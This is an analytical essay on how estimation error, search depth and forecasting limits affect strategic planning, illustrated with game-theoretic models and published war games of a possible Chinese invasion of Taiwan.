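The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, and in these the curse fades much more slowly than the original paper reported.

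| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the planner chooses. The overestimate causes harm when the planner then compares the chosen option with an alternative it understands well, such as leaving things as they are. If a government compares a thousand plans for a war and finds one that looks better than peace, it has probably greatly overestimated that plan.

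Length and breadth also compound each other's effect on error. Suppose a search tree has ten steps with ten options at each, all plans are equally good, and each branch adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A typical plan's estimate is then wrong by about 3 points, because its ten errors partly cancel. But a planner that takes the best-looking branch at each step overrates its plan by about 15 points, and one that searches all 10^10 plans overrates the winner by between 15 and 21. The overestimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the typical error grows only with the square root of that number.

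### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. If the true values of such options are normally distributed around an average m with variance τ², and an estimate V has an error variance of σ², the corrected value is

m + w × (V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to the average. If every option has the same m, τ² and σ², the correction changes the values the planner expects but not the ranking. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, it may also change which option ranks first.

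A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's result, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labelled 50. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is that number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Choosing the box with the highest label, 60, therefore yields five fewer coins than choosing the first box.

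The formula gets this right without using the true contents. The nine labels average 48.6, with a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. That makes w about 0.07 and reduces the estimate for the box marked 60 to 49.4, just below the certain 50. The result is fragile, because a planner who believed that the true contents varied with a standard deviation of more than about 3 coins would still choose that box.

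Other readers of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and this is the main difficulty in practice. The correction requires estimating how much the true values vary, how large the error in each estimate is, and how strongly the errors are correlated. A company that tests changes to its website can learn these from its earlier tests. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of correction to such tests, where the changes a company selects for launch tend to have inflated estimates. A planner comparing strategies for a war has no comparable record. The planner can still be sure that the best-looking plan's estimated value should be discounted, but has little basis for saying by how much.

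### Deeper search, worse moves

In the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl, among others, found artificial games in which a deeper minimax search led to worse moves. This effect, called *lookahead pathology*, can occur even with an exact model of the game's rules, because the evaluation function used where the search stops still makes errors.

A simple game shows how it works. Each position offers two moves, and a program that judges who is winning errs on one position in ten. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. To recognise this by looking one move ahead, the program has to judge both of those correctly, and it fails 19 per cent of the time. It does better on won positions, where it fails about 7 per cent of the time if the endings are won or lost independently of each other. On average the error rises from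 10 per cent without lookahead to 11.7 per cent with one move of it and 14.1 per cent with two. (This assumes that 62 per cent of positions are won for the player to move, the proportion that stays the same from one level to the next.)

The result reverses if neighbouring positions always favour the same player. The program's evaluations of those positions are then repeated estimates of the same thing, and looking two moves ahead reduces the error to between 2 and 4 per cent.

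*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises a 2010 paper by Nau and his colleagues that brought together the various explanations of pathology. Pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function can give only a few different scores. Chess mostly avoids it because a player who is ahead usually stays ahead for some time and chess programs score positions on a fine scale, though Nau and his colleagues found pathology in some parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah.

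Nguyen and Ramanujan then looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search. In their artificial games, a player in a winning position always has one move that keeps the position winning, and every other move makes it a losing one with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. They ran between 10 and 100,000 iterations on 500 games for each combination of settings. With a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse choices under every setting. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the program explored heavily. With a rate of 0.5, it almost never happened.

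They also proved that, with a critical rate of 1 and enough exploration, the program gets worse even with a perfect evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of the lines it has tried, and deep in the tree the proportion of winning positions is almost the same after a good first move as after a bad one. For 10,000 iterations, the proof requires the exploration constant C in the selection rule to be above 230,000, while programs normally use a value near 1. But in the experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values of C.

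Chess is surprisingly similar to these games. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move would have changed who was winning. They did not test whether longer searches make a real chess program worse, and the large gain that AlphaGo Zero got from search is strong evidence against any general problem in Go. War planning involves many options at each step, and planners often judge outcomes as coarsely as "we win" or "we lose". It is harder to say whether neighbouring situations have similar values, because most weeks of a crisis change little, but one border crossing can reverse every later judgement. The success of deep search in board games is therefore weak evidence that it would help in war planning.

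### How far ahead people can forecast politics

The error in a strategic model depends largely on how well people can predict political events. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts, mostly about events one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to predict more accurately than people from other fields or a simple extrapolation from past frequencies, and accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. The book contained no data on forecasts more than five years ahead, though journalists often cite it as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

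Tetlock had also asked some longer-range questions, and he could finally score the 25-year answers in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 forecasters from 1988 and 34 from 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions secede. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

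| Question | Years ahead | Share that happened | Forecasters' score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score a forecaster would have received by giving every country the same probability, equal to the share in the third column. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that share in advance.

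On both subjects, error increased the further ahead the forecasts looked, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear status. Part of the increase comes from the questions, because it is easy to score well on rare events and these events are less rare over 25 years than over five. Comparing the last two columns allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' lead over the base rate shrank from a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. On nuclear status, they did worse than the base rate at five years but much better at 25.

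Expertise improved forecasts only of nuclear status. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not. Specialists in borders and secession were no more accurate than the other forecasters.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against generalising from so small a study. All the successes on nuclear status came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Other evidence is scarce because many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and the information needed to check the rest may no longer exist, as Open Philanthropy found when it reviewed such forecasts.

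Language models that can forecast are only a few years old, so nobody can have scored one on a political forecast made ten years in advance. Asking a model today about 1997 is not a fair substitute, because its training data probably includes what happened. Good results from people or programs on questions that resolve within months don't establish how quickly accuracy falls over decades.

### Probabilities on a scenario tree

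An analyst who draws a tree of a possible war usually writes a probability on each branch and multiplies along the path. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.8, the whole path has a probability of 11 per cent. If the true figure at every step is 0.7, the path's probability is 3 per cent, and if it is 0.9, the path's probability is 35 per cent. A tenth was the smallest difference that Tetlock's forecasters could express on their scale, but errors of that size in either direction at every step give results that differ by a factor of about twelve. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but an analyst who is too optimistic about one step is often too optimistic about the next.

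Small probabilities cause particular trouble. Tetlock's forecasters could answer only in tenths, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. In a search tree, a probability of zero removes a branch and everything beyond it. People also tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. A 1 per cent risk each year, if the years are independent, becomes 63 per cent over a century. Most of the forecasters who gave an event at least a 10 per cent chance within five years gave it a lower chance over ten and 25 years than the same calculation implies.

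One war also cannot show whether the probabilities were right. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, while the others put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no such attack occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had. A single history is not enough to tell whether their lower figure was more accurate or they were lucky.

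The final number on a long branch is therefore best read as a rough range, even if the analyst calculated it to two decimal places. A tree can still help an analyst see which events a plan depends on. But if one plan beats another by a few points, and changing several branches by a tenth would reverse the order, the tree gives no reason to prefer the higher-scoring plan.

### What a plan doesn't need to predict

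A defender of long plans can object that a plan can succeed even if many of its predictions are wrong. Planners can revise as they go. The planner in *HaM-World* starts again from a real observation at every step, so it never needs an accurate forecast twenty steps ahead. Some outcomes can also be reached in many ways. If each of a plan's ten steps goes as predicted with probability 0.9, the plan succeeds 35 per cent of the time when it needs all ten, and 99 per cent of the time when any seven are enough.

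Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar dispute over long-range forecasting. Optimists believe that many social systems correct small disturbances, which makes parts of the distant future fairly predictable. Sceptics answer that other systems amplify disturbances, and that nobody can tell in advance which kind they face. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecaster did not need to know which governments would be in office or what crises would come first. But Tetlock and colleagues quoted this forecaster because the prediction came true, so the example was itself selected from a large group for its success.

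The reply is sound when mistakes become visible early enough for the planner to change course. It is much weaker for irreversible decisions, such as a declaration of war. A government can revise its later actions, but it has to decide whether to declare war using the forecasts it has at the time.

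## A game tree for a war over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be an irreversible decision of this kind, and several writers have drawn game trees for it. One of the smallest appears in *Why I think an invasion of Taiwan probably means WW3*, which the economics writer Noah Smith published in his newsletter Noahpinion in October 2022. Smith was visiting Taiwan, where people told him they weren't sure the United States would come to their aid. He drew the tree to explain why he thought an invasion would probably lead to a war between the United States and China even if the US government didn't intend to fight one.

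### Three moves

China first decides whether to invade. If it invades, it also decides whether to begin with a surprise attack on US bases in the region, such as the air base on Guam. It might strike first because its transport ships would be easy targets for nearby US forces. With the bases out of action, the United States would have to bring ships and aircraft from much further away. The United States then decides whether to fight.

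Smith gives China's leaders a payoff of 100 for conquering Taiwan, 0 for not invading and −100 for invading and failing. The United States gets 100 for defeating an invasion and −100 for fighting and losing. If it stays out, it gets 0 if its bases are untouched and −200 if China has struck them, because he thinks any US government would have to respond to a second Pearl Harbor. If the United States fights, China wins with a probability of 80 per cent if it has struck the bases and 20 per cent if it hasn't.

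| China | United States | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invades without a strike | Fights | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−100) = −60 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60 |
| Invades without a strike | Stays out | 100 | 0 |
| Invades with a strike | Fights | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−100) = −60 |
| Invades with a strike | Stays out | 100 | −200 |

Backward induction starts with the United States. If its bases are untouched, it prefers fighting (60) to staying out (0). After a strike it will probably lose, but it still prefers fighting (−60) to doing nothing (−200). China therefore expects the United States to fight in either case, so its own payoff is 60 if it invades with a strike, −60 if it invades without one, and 0 if it doesn't invade. It invades and strikes the bases, and the two countries go to war.

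Smith says of his numbers, "I'm going to make them up." He writes that game theory works well for auctions, where the payoffs are money and everyone knows the order of moves. In war and diplomacy, he thinks it can help explain ideas but can't predict what will happen. He wanted readers to consider the US response separately for the cases with and without a strike, instead of asking in general how likely the United States is to defend Taiwan.

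### How easily the solution changes

Even an explanatory tree should be tested, because its lesson may depend on the numbers. Suppose defeat would be worse for China's leaders than −100, perhaps because they would fall from power. Invading with a strike is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2x to them, where x is their payoff for defeat. This equals zero at x = −400, so they don't invade if x is below −400.

Now suppose that China's chance of winning without a strike, p, is higher. The United States expects 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p from fighting, which is negative once p exceeds 50 per cent. It then stays out unless China strikes its bases, and China takes Taiwan without striking them. Raising p from 49 to 51 per cent therefore changes the solution from a war between great powers to one in which the two powers don't fight.

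The same test works for all nine numbers in the game. In each row below, x replaces one number while the other eight keep Smith's values.

| Number changed | Original value | Break-even calculation | Solution beyond that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's payoff for conquest | 100 | 0.8x − 20 = 0 | Below 25: no invasion |
| China's payoff for not invading | 0 | x = 80 − 20 | Above 60: no invasion |
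| China's payoff for defeat | −100 | 80 + 0.2x = 0 | Below −400: no invasion |
| China's chance of winning after a strike | 80% | 100x − 100(1 − x) = 0 | Below 50%: no invasion |
| China's chance of winning without a strike | 20% | 100(1 − x) − 100x = 0 | Above 50%: invasion, no strike, US stays out |
| US payoff for victory | 100 | 0.8x − 20 = 0 | Below 25: invasion, no strike, US stays out |
| US payoff for staying out, bases untouched | 0 | x = 80 − 20 | Above 60: invasion, no strike, US stays out |
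| US payoff for defeat | −100 | 20 + 0.8x = −200 | Below −275: invasion, strike, US stays out |
| US payoff for staying out after a strike | −200 | x = 20 − 80 | Above −60: invasion, strike, US stays out |

Changing any one of the nine numbers far enough prevents the war between the great powers, but in five of the nine cases China still invades Taiwan. Several of the changes needed are large, which would be reassuring if the original numbers were measurements, but Smith points out that even the best military analysts don't know how likely the United States is to win.

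China may also be unsure what the United States will do. Let q be the chance, in China's estimate, that the United States fights when its bases are untouched. Invading without a strike is then worth

100 × (1 − q) − 60 × q = 100 − 160q

Smith works this out for q = 20 per cent and gets 68, which is better than the 60 from striking, so China leaves the bases alone. The two options are equal at q = 25 per cent, and China strikes if it puts the chance of US intervention any higher.

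This threshold is more robust than the others because it doesn't depend on the values that China's leaders put on conquest and defeat. An invasion in this game ends in one or the other, so China prefers whichever way of invading is less likely to end in defeat. The chance of defeat is 0.2 with a strike and 0.8q without one, and 0.8q is smaller only if q is below 25 per cent. The leaders' values still determine whether China invades at all. The result assumes that the United States is certain to fight after a strike, and that the strike has no other downside for China.

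Smith also makes a slip in an update to the post. He supposes that defeat would be worth −1,000 to China, and suggests that China might then strike the bases "just to be on the safe side". But on his other numbers, striking is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −120, so China would do better not to invade. A strike would be worthwhile only if it raised China's chance of victory above 91 per cent. Invading without a strike is worth 100 − 880q in this case, so China would try it only if it put q, the chance of US intervention, below about 11 per cent.

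### Adding what the tree leaves out

Smith names several things that he left out, including blockades, military build-ups and nuclear strikes, and adding just one of them can change the solution. Suppose China could also blockade the island, and that success would be worth as much as conquest while failure would cost China 20 in lost trade and prestige (these numbers are invented too). If the blockade works with probability b, it is worth 100b − 20(1 − b), which is more than 60 whenever b is above two-thirds. China would then choose the blockade, and the war in the original solution would not start. A commenter on the post expected a blockade for a different reason, that Beijing could control it more easily than an invasion.

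Another commenter pointed out that the US has a major base on Okinawa, which is closer to Taiwan than Guam is. Okinawa is Japanese territory, so a strike there would be an attack on Japan. The tree should therefore include Japan's decision, and perhaps those of South Korea and Australia.

If five actors each choose among six options in each of eight rounds, the tree has 6^40 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^31. Every ending needs a payoff for each actor, and every chance event needs a probability. Cutting each actor to two options still leaves 2^40 paths, about a trillion.

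No analyst would write down so many values by hand. A formula could generate them from a few quantities, such as ships lost, territory held and trade interrupted, but the analyst would then have to find the right formula. That would mean deciding how many ships an island is worth to a Chinese leader, and whether a Japanese prime minister would see it the same way. Smith had to make nine such judgements and invented all of them.

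### How formal models stay small

Researchers who model such conflicts more formally keep their trees nearly as small. The game in Wu's master's thesis, *Peace or War in the Taiwan Strait* (2003), has three players with one choice each. The United States decides whether to promise to defend Taiwan, Taiwan decides whether to declare independence, and China decides whether to attack, which gives eight possible endings. Using symbols instead of numbers lets Wu derive conditions that hold for any values.

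The most useful of these concerns the US promise. Let p be China's chance of winning against Taiwan alone and h the amount by which US help reduces it. Let i and u be what Taiwanese independence and unification with China are worth to the United States, and w the cost of joining the war. The United States expects (p − h)u + (1 − p + h)i − w if it joins and pu + (1 − p)i if it doesn't. Joining is better when

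i − u > w/h

The promise is therefore credible if the United States cares a lot about the outcome, can fight at a low cost, and would make a large difference. Wu uses this condition to explain why the United States makes such a promise while France, which has little at stake in the region, and the Philippines, which has little power to affect the result, do not. The promise could become less credible as China's forces modernise, because w tends to rise and h to fall. However, the model has 16 quantities for its eight endings, and Wu concedes that it tends to oversimplify the relations between the three players.

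Alexandre-Mendes (2025), in *Strategic Bundle Analysis*, keeps the tree small by choosing where it starts. He uses a method devised by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in which the analyst lists each actor's aims, fears and options, builds a tree from them, and removes the irrational branches. His tree has 11 endings and starts with Beijing seeing a chance to negotiate with Washington about Taiwan, which he admits may not be the most likely start. In the ending he finds most rational, the talks fail and China responds in a limited way, with military drills, a partial blockade or the seizure of small islands.

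He reaches this result by argument, without assigning payoffs to the endings. He rules out a full-scale war partly because of its high costs and risks. But leaders sometimes accept these, and whether they would do so over Taiwan is a large part of what such an analysis should establish. Removing an ending from the tree because it seems unlikely therefore assumes part of the conclusion. Backward induction would keep war in the tree and compare its value with that of the alternatives at the point where a leader has to choose.

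Löchel and Tang (2024), in *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century*, a working paper from the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, reduce the conflict to two countries with two moves each. On the economic level, each can cooperate or restrict trade and technology. If both restrict, they enter a game of chicken on the military level, in which each can "turn" (de-escalate) or "stay" (escalate). If both turn, each gets 0. If only one stays, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both stay, each gets −10. When one country moves first, it stays and the other turns, because −1 is better than −10.

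Löchel and Tang then change the payoffs to represent different situations. If the United States recognised Taiwan's independence, for example, backing down might cost China more than a war, so China would stay. If an attack on Taiwan would harm China even without US resistance, China would turn. They also consider a "latent conflict", such as an arms race, in which each country gets −1 instead of −10 when both stay. They judge a latent conflict much more likely than open war.

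Löchel and Tang's result depends mostly on the payoffs, which they themselves call arbitrary. They caution that they have little data and limited military knowledge. They also say their conclusion assumes that nobody challenges the One China policy and that China doesn't try to take Taiwan by force. The second assumption rules out the first move in Smith's tree, so their result, which describes the rivalry without an invasion, is compatible with his, which describes what follows one.

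Modelling a crisis as chicken also rules out deliberate war before the analysis begins. In chicken, war is the worst outcome for both sides, and Zagare points out in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that rational players who know this will never choose it.

### Deterrence as a ranking of four outcomes

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour developed perfect deterrence theory partly to remove this restriction. In one of its basic games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, a defender either concedes or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger either backs down or fights. Each player only has to rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Zagare works through three versions of the game. In each cell, the challenger's rank comes first.

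| Version | Status quo | Defender concedes | Challenger backs down | Conflict | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Conflict |
| B | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Status quo |
| C | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Defender concedes |

In version A, the defender would rather fight than concede, so its threat is credible. Deterrence still fails because the challenger prefers fighting to the status quo. In version B, neither side would carry out its threat to fight, yet the status quo survives. The challenger would back down if the defender resisted, so the defender can safely resist, and the challenger gains nothing by making a demand. Version C differs from B only in how the challenger ranks its two worst outcomes. The challenger would now rather fight than back down, so the defender concedes.

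In Smith's numbers, China values a war that begins with a strike at 60 and the status quo at 0. Like the challenger in version A, it would therefore attack despite even a sincere US threat to fight. If China values defeat at less than −400, it prefers the status quo to war, and the same threat deters it.

Because these games involve no chance, any payoffs with the same ranking give the same solution. The analyst therefore needs neither probabilities nor a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. The drawback is that "conflict" becomes a single outcome with a fixed rank. To decide where it ranks for China, somebody still has to weigh the chance of victory against the consequences of defeat, as Smith did, and the tree does not include that judgement.

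### What each side has to know

All these solutions assume that the players know a lot about each other. To solve Smith's game, the United States only needs to know its own payoffs, because it moves last. China has to know the US payoffs too, and be confident that the United States will act on them. If China moved again after the US decision, the United States would need to know China's payoffs, and China would need to know what the United States believed about them. Each further change of turn adds another layer of beliefs.

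Smith gives an example in which a false belief causes a war. Suppose that defeating an invasion is worth only 20 to the United States, but China believes it is worth 100. The United States would expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4 from fighting if its bases were untouched, so it would stay out. China, expecting a fight, strikes first. The United States then expects 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 100 = −76 from fighting, which is still better than the −200 from staying out, so it goes to war. China gets 60 instead of the 100 it could have had, and the United States gets −76 instead of 0. This supports his claim that war could come even if the United States had not meant to fight.

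Game theorists handle such doubts by letting each player assign probabilities to the other's possible preferences. The tree then has to cover every type of opponent, and it often has more than one solution. Zagare and Kilgour's models with this kind of uncertainty always have an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo. But according to Zagare, they nearly always have others, and some allow a limited or all-out war. The same conditions can therefore lead to peace or war, and analysts can almost never rule out either.

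In two equilibria of a larger escalation game, the challenger starts a crisis because it expects the defender to give way, and is surprised when the defender resists. In the first, the challenger concludes that the defender would also match any further escalation, so it stops. In the second, it still expects the defender to give in under more pressure, so it escalates, and the result is all-out war if it is wrong. Zagare reads the Cuban missile crisis as the first kind, because the Soviet leaders came to believe that the United States would remove their missiles by force if necessary. He reads the First World War as the second. He chose these explanations knowing how both crises had ended, whereas a government in the middle of a crisis has to guess which kind it is in.

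### Players with limited foresight

Backward induction also assumes that everyone can see to the end of the tree. The economist Philippe Jehiel has modelled players who can't. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) describes a *limited foresight equilibrium*, in which players forecast only the next few moves, including their own, and choose what looks best over that period. Unlike minimax, it doesn't require the players to have opposed interests. *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) requires these forecasts to be correct, even for situations that the players never reach.

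His simplest example has one player, who can take 1 and stop, or take 0 and continue to a second choice, between 2 and 0. If the player takes the 2, the final choice is between −½ and −1. If the player takes the 0, it is between 2 and −1. The best plan is to take 0 twice and then 2, for a total of 2.

Now suppose the player can see only one choice ahead. From experience, the player knows that continuing leads to taking 0 at the second choice, but cannot yet see why. If the player weights the two possible endings after that equally, their average value is (2 − 1)/2 = ½. Continuing therefore looks worse than taking 1, so the player stops and gets half of what was available.

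With two players, limited foresight can be an advantage. In another of Jehiel's examples, player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L or R. They take turns, and after each move both receive a payoff that depends on their latest choices:

| | Player 2's latest move: L | Player 2's latest move: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's latest move: U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1's latest move: D** | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

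Player 2, who looks one move ahead, is tempted to play R against D because it gives player 2 a payoff of 6. A completely short-sighted player 1 responds to R by switching to U immediately, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Player 2 then gets only 2, so player 2 sticks to L and player 1 averages 3. A far-sighted player 1 expects player 2 to return to L on the next move whatever happens. Staying with D for both moves gives player 1 a total of 1 + 3 = 4, while switching to U gives 2 + 1 = 3, so player 1 tolerates R. Player 2 takes advantage by playing R every other time, and player 1's average falls to 2.

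The short-sighted player deters the opponent by retaliating without considering what comes next. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) finds a related effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in a game with directly opposed interests, a player who sees to the end can't do worse than a short-sighted one against an opponent who also sees to the end. War isn't such a game, so a government that plans further ahead than its rival may be less able to deter it if the rival knows the government would rather overlook a small provocation.

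Jehiel also models players who predict an opponent from its average behaviour. Suppose that player A moves first and third, player B moves second, and each can "take", which ends the game, or "pass". If B takes, B gets 2. If B passes, B gets 1 if A then takes and 4 if A passes. In the equilibrium he describes, A always passes on the first turn and always takes on the last. If B could tell the two turns apart, B would take and get 2. But if B knows only that A passes half the time, passing looks worth (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so B passes and gets 1. A government would make the same error if it noted that a rival had backed down in half of all past crises but ignored that the rival had done so only when little was at stake.

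These models describe a conflict over Taiwan less well than they describe chess or regular trade disputes. Jehiel justifies the correct forecasts by assuming that players have met the same situation many times and learned what follows. China and the United States have never fought over an invasion of Taiwan, so neither has been able to learn how the other would respond. Rampal (2022) partly addresses this in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* by letting players differ in how far ahead they can see and be unsure how far their opponents can see. But the analyst then needs even more probabilities that nobody can measure.

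### What a small tree can establish

A small tree is useful for refuting general claims, because one consistent counterexample is enough. The claim that the great powers can't go to war unless the United States intends to fight fails in the case where victory is worth only 20 to the United States, and the claim that a credible threat always deters fails in version A of the deterrence game. The analyst invented the numbers in both cases, but that doesn't matter as long as they are possible.

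A tree can also show which facts a decision depends on. With a threshold of 25 per cent, a US planner can see that if Beijing is already set on invading, reducing its doubts about US intervention could make a strike on the bases more likely, unless the bases are also hard to destroy. If a strike raised China's chance of winning to only 40 per cent, the threshold would rise from 25 to 75 per cent. This is a useful argument for protecting airfields, and the planner can make it without estimating what Taiwan is worth to anyone.

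Researchers can test some general patterns against history. Zagare cites a study by Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. They had deduced from perfect deterrence theory that settlements imposed by one side should last longer than negotiated ones, and the data supported this. To test the theory's predictions about which outcomes occur, Quackenbush first had to construct measures of what each state wanted. He found the predictions "generally supported by the empirical record". Zagare is one of the theory's creators and so hardly a neutral judge of this evidence, but it comes from many cases, whereas there are no past cases for testing a tree of one possible war.

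These models don't give the probability of a war over Taiwan. Smith's solution is a war between great powers, Alexandre-Mendes's is a limited escalation, and Löchel and Tang's is a long arms race, largely because the models start at different points and allow different moves. The number of models that end in war therefore depends on what the modellers chose to include. The trees are also a weak way to find the best plan, since they can only rank the options that somebody has put in. China's best choice might be a blockade, a cyberattack or an offer that nobody has thought of yet, which is one reason military planners also play out such conflicts with people on each side.

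## War games and simulations of great-power conflict

A war game follows one possible war from start to finish, whereas a game tree sets out many at once. The players choose, the organisers work out the results, and the players choose again from the new situation. Nobody has to list the branches in advance or put a value on every ending, so the players can try moves that the designers never considered. But even a series of games covers only a small sample of the possible wars, and that sample depends on who plays and what rules the designers wrote.

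A war game is therefore much like one simulated game in Monte Carlo tree search, except that experts choose the moves instead of a quick rule. A program can play thousands of simulated games from one position, but a research team can run only a few dozen war games because each one needs a roomful of experts.

### The CSIS games

In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *The First Battle of the Next War*, a study by Cancian and Heginbotham that used a war game to examine a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team ran the game 24 times. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

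That game had no nuclear weapons, so CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added them for a second study, with a grant from the US Department of Defense, and ran it 15 times. In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham call the outcome of three of these runs a nuclear holocaust. According to the full report, *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024), 85 experts took part, nearly all of them only once. They played the military commanders of the United States, China and Japan in a war set in 2028, and the US team also controlled Taiwan's forces. Each turn covered three and a half days. The organisers settled battles with probability tables, and after every turn the teams could offer each other a ceasefire.

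| Ending | Games |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire, and China withdraws from Taiwan | 5 |
| Ceasefire, and China keeps an enclave on Taiwan | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties | 3 |
| Return to the situation before the war | 1 |
| No settlement by the end of play | 1 |

In 12 of the games the China team reached a crisis, usually between the third and fifth weeks, as its invasion force ran short of supplies and faced defeat. Seven of those teams asked to use nuclear weapons. Two US teams responded by withdrawing and one by attacking China's nuclear forces, and those three games ended with a Chinese enclave. Three US teams attacked targets in Chinese cities, which led to the three strategic exchanges. The seventh US team used nuclear weapons against the Chinese troops on Taiwan, and that game ended with a return to the status quo.

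### What fifteen games can show

Three exchanges in 15 games is 20 per cent. Even on the generous assumption that each game was an independent random draw from all the wars that could follow from the same start, the result is compatible with true rates from about 4 per cent to 48 per cent, the standard 95 per cent interval. At a true rate of 4 per cent, three or more exchanges in 15 games would have a probability of roughly one in forty, as would three or fewer at 48 per cent. Estimating a rate near 20 per cent to within five points would take about 250 games.

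Rare endings may not appear in the 15 games. An ending that happens in one war out of ten has about a 21 per cent chance of never appearing in them.

The evidence about particular decisions is thinner still. Cancian and his co-authors judge that a strike on Chinese operational forces was the best nuclear response to Chinese first use, but only one US team tried it. They also warn that attacks on cities led to further escalation in all three cases. That result is compatible with any true rate above 29 per cent, so the warning is convincing mostly because of the logic of retaliation, not the count. The 15 games were also spread over six scenarios, with two or three games in each. The scenarios differed in what US forces could attack on the Chinese mainland and in whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

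All this assumes that the games were random draws, which they were not. The players could only recommend nuclear use, and the organisers, acting as the national leaders, approved every request without telling the players beforehand that they would. The organisers wanted to see as many nuclear wars as possible, which was sensible for studying what happens after first use, but a real leader might refuse. Cancian and his co-authors say that nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from their results.

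Other choices were the same in every game. Japan let the United States use its bases, no other power took advantage of the war, and Taiwan never surrendered, since no team represented its government. The combat tables tended to give China early success followed by mounting losses at sea, and this largely produced the crisis in which so many China teams were tempted to use nuclear weapons. The designers think the tables reflect the most likely course of such a war, and they may be right, but playing more games with the same tables would not test that.

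CSIS's *Lights Out?* covers another 26 games, which start with a Chinese blockade instead of an invasion. None of the three series can show which of these China would choose, because the designers chose the scenario before play began.

### Automated war games at RAND

One way to run more war games is to replace the players with programs. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces, tried this in the 1980s. Its Strategy Assessment Center, under Paul Davis, built a system that could play out a war between the United States and the Soviet Union without human players. A "Red Agent" made the Soviet decisions, a "Blue Agent" the American ones and a "Green Agent" those of other countries, while a simulation calculated the results of the fighting. A person could take over any of the agents' roles.

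The Red and Blue agents chose from a library of war plans that experts had written in advance. Each plan was a branching script that specified when to start the next phase and when to ask the political leadership for a new decision. Choosing among a handful of these high-level, contingent plans is a far smaller problem than choosing every move.

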